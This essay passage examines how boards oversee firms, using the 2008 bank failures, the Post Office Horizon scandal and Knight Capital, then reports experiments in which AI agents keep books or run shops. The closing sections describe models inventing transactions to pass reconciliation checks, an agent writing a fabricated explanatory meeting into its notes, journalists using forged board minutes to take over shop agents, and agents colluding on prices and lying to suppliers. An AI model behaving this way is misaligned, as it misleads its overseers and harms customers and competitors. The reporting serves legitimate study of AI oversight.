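Many of the swaps contained a clause that required AIG to hand over cash as security if the market value of the insured tranche fell, even if no borrower had defaulted. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion. The chief executive, the finance chief and the chief risk officer later told the inquiry that they had not known about the clause until the demands began. It is a real example of a term like the ruinous one in the hypothetical steel contract.

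Thirty-seven deals in about ten months is less than one a week, so the number of deals didn't prevent anyone from reading the contracts. A lawyer could have explained the clause to the board in a few minutes. But AIG's managers relied on a model that estimated how likely the tranches were to suffer losses from defaults and didn't cover demands for cash. This is a mild form of unintelligibility, since the executives could easily have understood the danger if someone had described it.

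On 29 November 2007, AIG's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), told the chief executive and the finance chief that the company might have a material weakness in how it managed the risk of these swaps. A material weakness is a flaw in internal control serious enough to let a material misstatement through. A week later the chief executive told investors he was confident in AIG's valuations. The audit committee discussed PwC's concerns in January 2008, and in February AIG announced that PwC had found a material weakness. Unlike Lehman's auditor, PwC did give a warning, but AIG had already sold the swaps by then.

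Joseph St. Denis, whom AIG had hired to improve accounting in the division that sold the swaps, resigned in October 2007. He told a congressional committee that the head of the division had kept him out of the valuations. Mother Jones' *Why AIG Went Down* (2008) describes the committee's documents as a record of warnings from regulators, auditors and employees that AIG's disclosures were insufficient. So besides the ignorance at the top of the company, there was some concealment from investors.

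By September 2008 AIG could not meet the demands for cash, and the government provided an $85 billion rescue. The authorities eventually approved $182.3 billion in support, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped buy many of the insured CDOs and later made a profit on them. The model's forecast of eventual losses may therefore have been less wrong than AIG's collapse suggests, but AIG ran out of cash before those losses could be known.

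### Banks that reacted earlier

Several competitors had the same ratings and similar models, but some reduced their exposure in time. In December 2006 the mortgage traders at Goldman Sachs lost money several days in a row. The bank marked down its mortgage holdings to match a falling market index and posted the losses daily. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Goldman's analysts briefed the finance chief and the chief risk officer on the main risks, and executives decided the next day to cut the bank's exposure.

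They paid attention to a price from outside the bank and to losses that were too regular to dismiss, so none of them needed to read the mortgages. UBS's analysts were also asking in early 2007 whether that index gave better values than the bank's models, but UBS added to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter. Goldman's traders may have been lucky as well as careful, and a single success can't show whether luck played a part.

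The Senior Supervisors Group, a committee of bank supervisors from five countries, made a broader comparison in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). It found that the firms that coped better shared information across departments and made their own estimates of what complex securities were worth. Some sold a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. Firms that did worse tended to rely on credit ratings and to leave each business line to judge its own risks. The supervisors compared the firms after the losses had begun, so they may have given too much credit to practices that the more successful firms happened to follow. Still, selling a small part of a holding is a good way to test its value when nobody can calculate it reliably, and it would work just as well if AI had chosen the holding.

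The British government asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how banks were governed. His final report in November 2009 recommended that large banks have a board committee for risk, separate from the audit committee, and a chief risk officer with access to that committee. It also recommended that managers not be able to remove the officer without the board's agreement, and that non-executive directors of major banks spend 30 to 36 days a year on the job. Walker thought boards had failed mainly because directors didn't challenge executives, and that changing who sat on them would not be enough.

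The extra days would help directors question a risk officer, but would not give anyone enough time to read a bank's contracts. A director who read for eight hours on each of the 36 days, at two minutes a page, would finish 8,640 pages, less than a third of the documentation for one ordinary CDO.

### What the statistical studies found

Case studies can't show whether the unlucky banks had worse boards than the others. Several economists have tested this by comparing many firms.

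Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 large financial firms in 30 countries. They used regressions to relate each board's composition before the crisis to the firm's share return from January 2007 to September 2008, allowing for other differences between firms. Firms with a higher proportion of independent directors had lower returns, as did firms with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds.

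Firms with more independent boards also raised more new capital during the crisis. Selling shares at a very low price hurts the existing owners but makes the firm safer for lenders and depositors, so some of the poor returns may reflect prudence rather than a failure to notice the danger. The firms with more institutional owners, by contrast, had taken more risk before the crisis.

Financial expertise on the board did not protect banks either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, counted how many independent directors at American banks had a background in finance. Banks with more of these experts took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. The economists found no support in their data for the explanation that powerful chief executives had chosen experts who would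 approve anything.

The experts probably understood what they approved, but understanding a decision does not mean a director will stop it. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but they keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, so a director who serves them well may encourage a bank to take more risk. AI specialists on a board might likewise be more comfortable than other directors with letting agents run the company.

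Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) reached a more encouraging result in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large American banks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its senior executives and best-paid employees, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how far a bank's shares fall on their worst days.

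Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each bank's index with its results the following year. A higher index was again associated with lower tail risk, and also with higher profit relative to assets. This makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one crisis.

Independence gives directors less reason to hide a problem, but doesn't inform them of it. Lehman's independent directors, for example, learned nothing about Repo 105. Expertise helps directors judge a position only once they have heard about it. A risk department works inside the firm every day, can see positions before anyone summarises them and, if it has enough authority, can refuse a trade. In its letter, the regulator criticised Citigroup's risk department for lacking authority. According to Lanka Business Online, UBS admitted that its own risk department had not sufficiently challenged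 the CDO traders.

These studies still can't prove that stronger risk management caused the smaller losses. A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous mortgages, so the officer may have made little difference. Following the same banks over many years helps account for differences that stay constant, but not for a new chief executive who changes risk management and lending at the same time. A risk officer's pay and rank are also indirect measures of influence. If every bank raised them, some risk officers would still be ignored.

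None of these banks was close to being run by AI, so the size of any benefit might be quite different at a company that is. If a risk department received its information from the company's AI agents, it would have the rank that Ellul and Yerramilli measured but not the direct access that probably made that rank useful.

### How far the banks resemble an AI-run firm

These firms most resemble an AI-run company in how information reached their directors. Each firm had more detail than its directors could use, so people below them chose what to leave out. They left out insured positions at UBS, a contract clause at AIG and mid-quarter figures at Lehman. An AI-run company would have to make similar choices, and its directors would find it just as hard to notice what was missing.

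Banks also made the same mistakes as each other. Haldane argued that they had adopted similar strategies and risk models, so the system was fragile even though each bank looked safe on its own. He found that from 2004 to 2007 the average correlation between the returns of banks, insurers and hedge funds was above 0.9, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. Companies whose agents run on a few popular AI models could repeat this pattern. An auditor who compared one such company with its competitors might mistake a shared error for normal practice.

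On some points the comparison favours AI. UBS had trouble adding up its own mortgage exposure because its systems were poor and its reports left out insured positions. Software that can read every contract could produce the gross total every morning, and could have listed every AIG swap with a cash clause. Somebody would still have to ask for the total or the list, but getting an answer would take much less work, and a board could ask for hundreds of such figures.

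The differences that would make an AI-run firm harder to check involve people. Traders and managers built these positions over months or years and discussed them with colleagues and in emails. Someone inside usually understood at least part of the danger. Kelly knew what Repo 105 was for, Bowen knew the mortgages were bad, and AIG's executives were worried about subprime loans in 2005. At UBS, the knowledge was more scattered.

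Kelly, Bowen and St. Denis did not prevent the losses, and the executives who could have acted did not. At Goldman Sachs, however, worried employees reached executives who acted within days. An AI-run firm could assign agents to look for problems and report them to the board. If these agents didn't share the other agents' blind spots, this might work better than relying on an employee's courage.

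Investigators also relied on people to reconstruct what had happened. The American inquiry interviewed more than 700 witnesses, and Valukas interviewed more than 250. He was able to establish the purpose of Repo 105 partly because the controller told him. Examiners of an AI-run firm might have more complete transaction records than he did, but they would have fewer people to ask about the purpose of a transaction. They could question the AI agents, or rerun them on the same information, and would then have to decide whether the answers explained the original decision or were merely plausible.

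Speed is another difference. AIG took about ten months to complete those 37 deals, and UBS was still adding super-seniors in the second quarter of 2007, months after Goldman had begun to sell. A director who asked the right question in January could have prevented part of the loss. Agents that can sign thousands of contracts overnight could build a position of similar size before the next board meeting, so a firm using them would need to set a limit on the total beforehand.

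## Two inquiries into software failures: the Post Office and Knight Capital

People built the positions that ruined the banks, and software mostly helped them track those positions. At the UK Post Office and the American broker Knight Capital, software did the work that people were supposed to check. Neither case involved AI agents. The Post Office's software produced wrong accounts for years while the company insisted they were right. Knight's software made trades over 45 minutes that lost the company more than $460 million, and senior staff could see from the start that something odd was happening.

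### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

The British government owns the Post Office, but contractors called sub-postmasters run many of its branches. In 2000 the Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu later ran. Sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for false debts sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), explained how the system worked and why it went wrong.

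A branch was supposed to start each trading period of four or five weeks with its cash and stock matching Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every transaction and calculated what the branch should have at the end. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall.

Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £40,000 and pays out £35,000. It should have £15,000. If Horizon records one £2,000 deposit twice, it will show a balance of £17,000, and £2,000 will seem to be missing. The sub-postmaster can count the cash again, but it will still come to £15,000. Comparing two records is a good check only if the checker accepts that either could be wrong.

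One claimant, a Mr Latif, had trained other sub-postmasters for the Post Office. He testified that £2,000 disappeared from the system when he moved it from one terminal to another. The Post Office's witness replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser believed Latif, and compared the company's attitude to insisting that the earth is flat. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

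Fraser concluded that from 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon had caused any given shortfall. He did not rule on individual branches, and some shortfalls may well have come from carelessness or theft.

### What the company, its board and its auditor knew

The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to find out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Only the audit data showed which keys somebody had pressed in a branch, and the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for it.

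Fujitsu was much franker in its internal records than in its public statements. In February 2006 an employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu put some faults down to user error even though it had recorded that the Post Office's own auditors or visiting engineers had seen them happen. Its staff also debated whether to tell the Post Office and the sub-postmasters about certain bugs.

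Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, and an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. According to Fraser, Fujitsu tried to keep the extent of this remote access from the court until shortly before the 2019 trial, and may never have fully disclosed it to the Post Office. The extent became known largely because Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence. By then the Post Office had made misleading public statements about the access.

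Staff used one very powerful form of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once each working day. Nobody can say exactly what they did with it. Fujitsu had no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when someone logged on and off.

Ernst & Young gave a useful warning in its 2011 audit that too many people could alter the records, but nobody fixed these controls promptly. As Fraser describes it, the warning concerned access, not whether Horizon was creating false shortfalls. An auditor looking for material errors in the whole company's accounts might never have found those, because a false debt of £2,000 is trivial to the Post Office, even though it can ruin the person running a village branch. If the sub-postmaster paid it, the cash would match Horizon's figure again, leaving no discrepancy to investigate.

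The board received a different kind of warning in a strategy it approved in July 2016, which described the company's IT as "not fit for purpose, expensive and difficult to change". Fraser found this consistent with his own conclusions, but a director could have read it as an argument for buying better computers without realising that the company might have accused innocent people. In the same month, the Post Office's lawyers told the claimants that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

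On 1 July 2016, after reading a blog post about Horizon, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report. She said she was worried that the company or its suppliers seemed lax about £24,000. A senior manager ordered an urgent review but told staff later that day to stop work on it. The Post Office blacked out the reason in the emails it gave the court, and none of its witnesses explained it. Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for stopping the review.

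He did not decide who at the Post Office knew what, and the case did not depend on what ministers had heard as the company's owners. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, has investigated the wider history. It published its first volume, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. The final report had not been published when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* described September 2026 as the earliest possible date and a deeply unlikely one.

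The government's position as owner is therefore the least settled aspect of the case. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending Horizon. He expected ministers to say that the company operates at arm's length (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). An owner at arm's length relies heavily on what managers report, and the Post Office's managers relied on Fujitsu.

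### What the sub-postmasters could have told them

A sub-postmaster knew what had happened at the counter, and Fujitsu could see whether similar faults had occurred elsewhere. The Post Office often decided whom to pursue for shortfalls without knowing either.

Sub-postmasters could do little to investigate on their own. Horizon did not alert them to bugs, and their transaction logs were available for only 42 days, later 60. They could print the logs on till rolls, but these became impractically long in a busy branch. Each person also saw only a small part of the system, as Fraser noted, so nobody in a branch could tell that a fault was common.

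A single complaint was weak evidence of a bug, because someone who had stolen money would also blame the computer. If people in unconnected branches described the same strange event, it was harder to believe they were all lying or careless, but somebody had to compare the complaints to notice this. Fujitsu kept no full and accurate count of how many reported problems turned out to be bugs, and Fraser rejected the figures it did offer because staff had closed cases under misleading codes.

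Campaigners have since done this work for Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Beamish said that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it, so campaigners and others who came forward pieced together how it worked. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Post Office was opposing appeals against Capture convictions, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that they were unsafe. A year earlier, the company's chairman had admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" over Horizon (Post Office, 2025).

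In an AI-run firm, complaints from customers and suppliers would be among the few records that its agents had not written. The firm would probably use another agent to sort them, and that agent could label real faults as user error, as Fujitsu's staff did. A board could have someone independent read a random sample of the original complaints, including those the company had closed, and count how often people reported the same problem.

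### The presumption that computers work correctly

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever relied on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had worked properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. The Law Commission had recommended the repeal.

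The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that once someone shows the software may not have worked, the presumption no longer holds and the other side has to prove that it did work. But a defendant needs records to raise that doubt, and the accuser or its supplier usually holds them. Even hundreds of claimants with lawyers and an expert struggled to get Fujitsu's records. Fujitsu handed over some 5,000 entries from its log of known errors in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

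It is unclear how much the rule itself contributed to the scandal. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anybody cited the rule. Courts may have shared the widespread belief that an established computer system was probably right, and changing the law would not necessarily remove that belief.

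In January 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on reform. The ministry was concerned that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, so it preferred to limit any change to evidence that software generates, including AI, and to leave out what a device merely records.

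In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, but withdrew the amendment after debate (Hansard). When the Lords returned to the subject in March, one peer had the impression that the minister would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation (Hansard). Peers were still describing the presumption as current law.

An AI-run firm that accused an employee of theft could benefit from this rule, because a court might start by presuming that the records made by the firm's agents were right. Restoring section 69 would protect the employee better, but the test would be awkward to apply. It is fairly clear what it means for a till to work properly, but much less clear for an agent that interprets instructions and may not give the same answer twice.

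### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router divided a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100. The router had to stop sending child orders once it had bought the full amount.

An old feature called Power Peg had a counter for this purpose. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg would still stop correctly. These details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

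In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

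The programme began on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system started sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading started, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth turned on Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded the fills, but that information never reached the router.

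When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system couldn't match. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't show the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it. The screen also fell behind because there were so many trades.

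Technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran.

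The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No human could have reacted in time, but a connected limit might have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

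An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls that would block orders above a set capital threshold. Knight's compliance staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed little beyond that exact problem.

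In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate about the rule, after eight senior employees had signed theirs. Because of a drafting error, his certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, although he believed he was certifying that Knight complied. Better wording would not have changed how the router behaved. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

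### Different failures, different remedies

Knight's managers knew something was wrong but could not find the cause quickly enough. They needed an automatic limit on trading, and technicians needed clear instructions to disconnect a faulty system before diagnosing it. A limit set too low will also stop legitimate trades, but an AI-run firm would probably do well to accept some false alarms.

An automatic limit would have done little to help the sub-postmasters, because many of the shortfalls were small and the system treated them as debts, not signs of danger. The main obstacles were that sub-postmasters could not work out what Horizon had done and that Fujitsu withheld much of what it knew. The Post Office needed its own access to the data and someone who could investigate complaints without relying on the supplier. The sub-postmasters needed access to the same data before they had to pay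 or defend themselves in court.

Both cases lacked a simple control, a check by a second person. A second technician could have found Knight's missed server in time. At Fujitsu, the person who requested a change to branch data was often also responsible for monitoring it, the arrangement Fama and Jensen warned against. If an AI-run firm gives this kind of check to a second agent, that agent should look at the files actually on each server.

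Investigators could eventually explain both failures because the software followed fixed code. The SEC could trace Knight's loss to a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier. Horizon changed over time, but experts could still identify bugs in its successive versions. This took a lot of work: the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) disclosed 274,604 documents to the parties, heard 298 witnesses and sat for 226 days. Some logs can't be recovered because Fujitsu never kept them.

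An AI agent's mistake may not come from a faulty line of code. To rerun the decision, investigators would need the same model version, instructions and information. Companies can be slow to notice what their agents did, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. An AI-run firm would therefore have to save all three before it knew which decisions would matter.

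## Experiments in which AI keeps the books or runs a business

Researchers running an experiment, unlike investigators tracing a loss, can know the right answer in advance and measure how far an AI system strays from it. Since 2025 they have given AI systems a real company's books, the month-end paperwork of invented companies, simulated vending machines and a few real shops. These businesses are small or imaginary. Because developers replace models every few months, the percentages in these studies also go out of date faster than the kinds of mistake they describe.

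### A year of one company's accounts

In 2025 the accounting software company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test of whether AI could close a company's books, which means recording the month's transactions, checking the totals against outside records such as bank statements, and carrying the balances into the next month. Penrose used a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared each model's balances with a human accountant's. One of the test's makers wrote in a forum post, copied on frontpage, that Claude 4 and Grok 4 started strongly.

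Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later were more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, struggled to undo the mistakes, and eventually stopped trying. Each month began with the previous month's balances, so the errors accumulated. An owner who tested one of these systems for only one month would have seen nearly correct accounts.

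The models kept passing their reconciliation checks even as the books got worse. In a passage quoted in another discussion on frontpage, Penrose explained that a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. The instructions explicitly forbade this. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the models could write programs to do the sums.

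A "plug" is accountants' term for an entry that exists only to make two totals agree. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers make plugs too. But a company that relies on an agent to reconcile its accounts may take a passed check as evidence that the accounts are right, and in this experiment a passed check often wasn't evidence of that.

Penrose has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models need help with accounting. It also tested only one company's books, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. Later bookkeeping tests cover more companies, but in the two main ones below, a model's mistakes don't carry over from one month's accounts to the next. This carry-over was the most worrying feature of AccountingBench.

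### Month-end work in 2026

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks at ten invented companies. Accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as matching two sets of records or working out which costs belong in the month. Each model attempted every task eight times, and another AI system marked the answers against about 14 criteria per task. The marking system agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria the experts checked.

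Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the most of any model. Completing whole tasks was much harder. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks entirely right at least once in eight tries, also the most of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it got only about four tasks (2.6%) entirely right all eight times.

Getting a task entirely right is a strict standard, since a bookkeeper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 14 independent criteria would meet all of them only 49% of the time. The benchmark also uses companies whose tasks three earlier models had failed, so AI should do better on an ordinary month's bookkeeping. But it leaves out tasks in which the accountant has to ask someone a question, which is a large part of the job.

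When the three best models failed, they had usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. In one task, a company held $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the programme director as the donor's written permission and released the money. The resulting entry would have a document attached, so an auditor would discover the problem only by reading that document and asking whether its writer had the right to give permission.

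A practice task shows how a reconciliation can succeed and still miss an error. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers on a client's case and recorded the money as an expense. It should have recorded an asset, because the client was expected to repay it. The AI model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of payments that clients were expected to repay with the matching balance in the main ledger. Both showed zero because the payment was missing from each, so the model concluded that the accounts needed no change.

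Some models did much better with a larger computing budget. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with $1 of computing per task and 55.2% with a $50 limit, at an average cost of $32.36. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that higher score for $5.25. A company that quietly cut its computing budget could therefore get much worse books from the same agent. Within a fixed budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because those tasks were harder. It might therefore make sense for a person to check entries that took an unusually large amount of computing.

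Ramp, a finance software company that helped build the benchmark, has its own accounting agent, which the test did not cover. A version of Ramp's set-up for running agents improved scores by only 1.2 points on average.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce a full set of entries and a balance sheet from invoices, contracts and bank statements. The best of six models, GPT-5 on a low-effort setting, got about 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Gemini 3 Flash got 95% right when the transactions were simple, but only 2% when the documents combined several advanced problems, such as foreign currency and deferred tax.

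Some models were better at writing entries than at producing balance sheets from them. DeepSeek Chat reported the correct balance sheet only 7% of the time, but when the researchers added up its entries with ordinary software, the result was correct 47% of the time. Companies can easily avoid these addition errors by using such software themselves.

Errors in the supporting documents were harder to fix. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amounts. Telling it to cite more carefully barely helped, while removing all the irrelevant documents lowered that share by 26 percentage points. An auditor tracing such an entry would often find an invoice for something else, even though the total was right.

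*FinBalance* also included bundles of documents that contradicted one another, for which the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no accounts. Across all the models, something was flagged as wrong in about 80% of attempts. The researchers then told models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. Three models' rates of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points, but the same models became worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's reporting rate fell by 52 points, though this represents only 12 of the 23 contradictory bundles in the smaller set, and the fall for Gemini 3 Flash could have been chance. Still, the models seem to have treated mismatches as errors to remove, even when they should have reported them. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the agent's first answer and having a separate system look for contradictions.

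Other results depend heavily on the task. *FINCH* (2025) tested AI on messy spreadsheets and documents from real businesses, including Enron, and GPT 5.1 Pro completed 38.4% of the jobs, according to Paper Notes' *Finch*. ERP News reports that AI is over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much less accurate on more complex work. In an August 2026 ranking by the software seller DualEntry, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, Grok 4.5 came first of 42 models with a score of 84.2%.

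Routine classification has probably improved the most. Public Accountant reported that in 2025 Digits, another seller of accounting software, found no general-purpose model that classified more than 70% of transactions correctly. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* claims that the best models do better than outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The two tests used different data, and Digits sells a product that it ranks above both the models and the accountants. Human bookkeepers make errors too, so an AI-run firm can match an ordinary one without perfect books, but it needs to know roughly how many errors its books contain and in which direction they are biased.

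### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the manager of a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the office chat, while people restocked the shop.

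Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic reported that, for a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. An owner reading the shop's books might see only that some customers hadn't paid, but could find out why by asking those customers where they had been told to send the money.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next day it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After employees objected, Claudius wrote in its internal notes that it had met with Anthropic's security staff and been told that somebody had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could see immediately that no such meeting had happened, because its security team was nearby, but an auditor reading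 the notes a year later would have found a neat explanation of the odd event, written at the time.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still could not pay suppliers by itself, so a person saw every purchase before it happened, but there was no such check on prices, discounts or promises to customers.

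Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. A board that received only a monthly count of discounts would have seen the improvement but not these losses.

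Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thought the two shared many blind spots. This is a small, real example of the problem with having one agent approve another's work. A third agent, which made branded clothing, was more useful, and Anthropic thought this was partly because it had a separate job.

Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Under Cash's terms, if the market price moved away from $0.65 a pound, either the shop or the customer would pay the other the difference. A 1958 American law bans such contracts in onions. Another employee happened to see the exchange and mentioned the law, and Cash then cancelled the plan. Otherwise the contract might have stayed out of the accounts until January, because no money would have changed hands before then.

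The owners could read everything the agents wrote, but they read some of it late. They sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This did little harm at a snack shop, but it shows that people with access to a conversation may not read it in time, even when they are studying the agents closely.

### Forged board papers at the *Wall Street Journal*

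In mid-November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, described three weeks of losses in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version ran on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. One journalist spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity, accused it of breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

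The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while this version refused discounts and unusual orders. Then the journalist Katherine Long gave it a document purporting to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun to the newsroom. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after some discussion the two agents accepted it and made everything free again.

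Stern could see the prices on the machine and read the agents' private chat, so the owners' side soon learned what the agents were doing. The machine had no sensors, so the agents knew what was on the shelves only because Stern typed it in. One morning she found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because Claudius had said it had left some there.

In this case, someone outside the company deceived the agents. The forgery would also have confused anyone who checked the shop afterwards, because each step would appear properly authorised. The files would contain a board resolution, a message passing it to the chief executive and a decision that complied with it. A real board could guard against this by requiring agents to confirm any change to their authority through a channel that customers can't write to, and by keeping its own copy of its minutes.

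Anthropic told Stern that the agents may have lost track of their instructions as the conversation grew, and that the model had fewer safeguards than the version it sells. The journalists were also trying to break the system, which most customers of a steel manufacturer would not do. But a customer who did try could steal more from a steel manufacturer than the journalists could get in this experiment.

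### Good results in a simulated business

Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which each model runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The published score is the average of five runs, so it can be high even if one of the five businesses fails. That risk matters to a real owner, who gets only one run.

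In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs let Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco and email one another under false names. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and sent false statements to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

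Claude Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. (Retail Systems calls this profit, but the balance includes whatever money the business started with.) Owners who judged the business by its results would have been pleased, and the balance would have given them no reason to read the emails, which contained the evidence of price fixing. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are generally illegal in the United States, so a real company might have owed far more than $11,182 in fines and damages.

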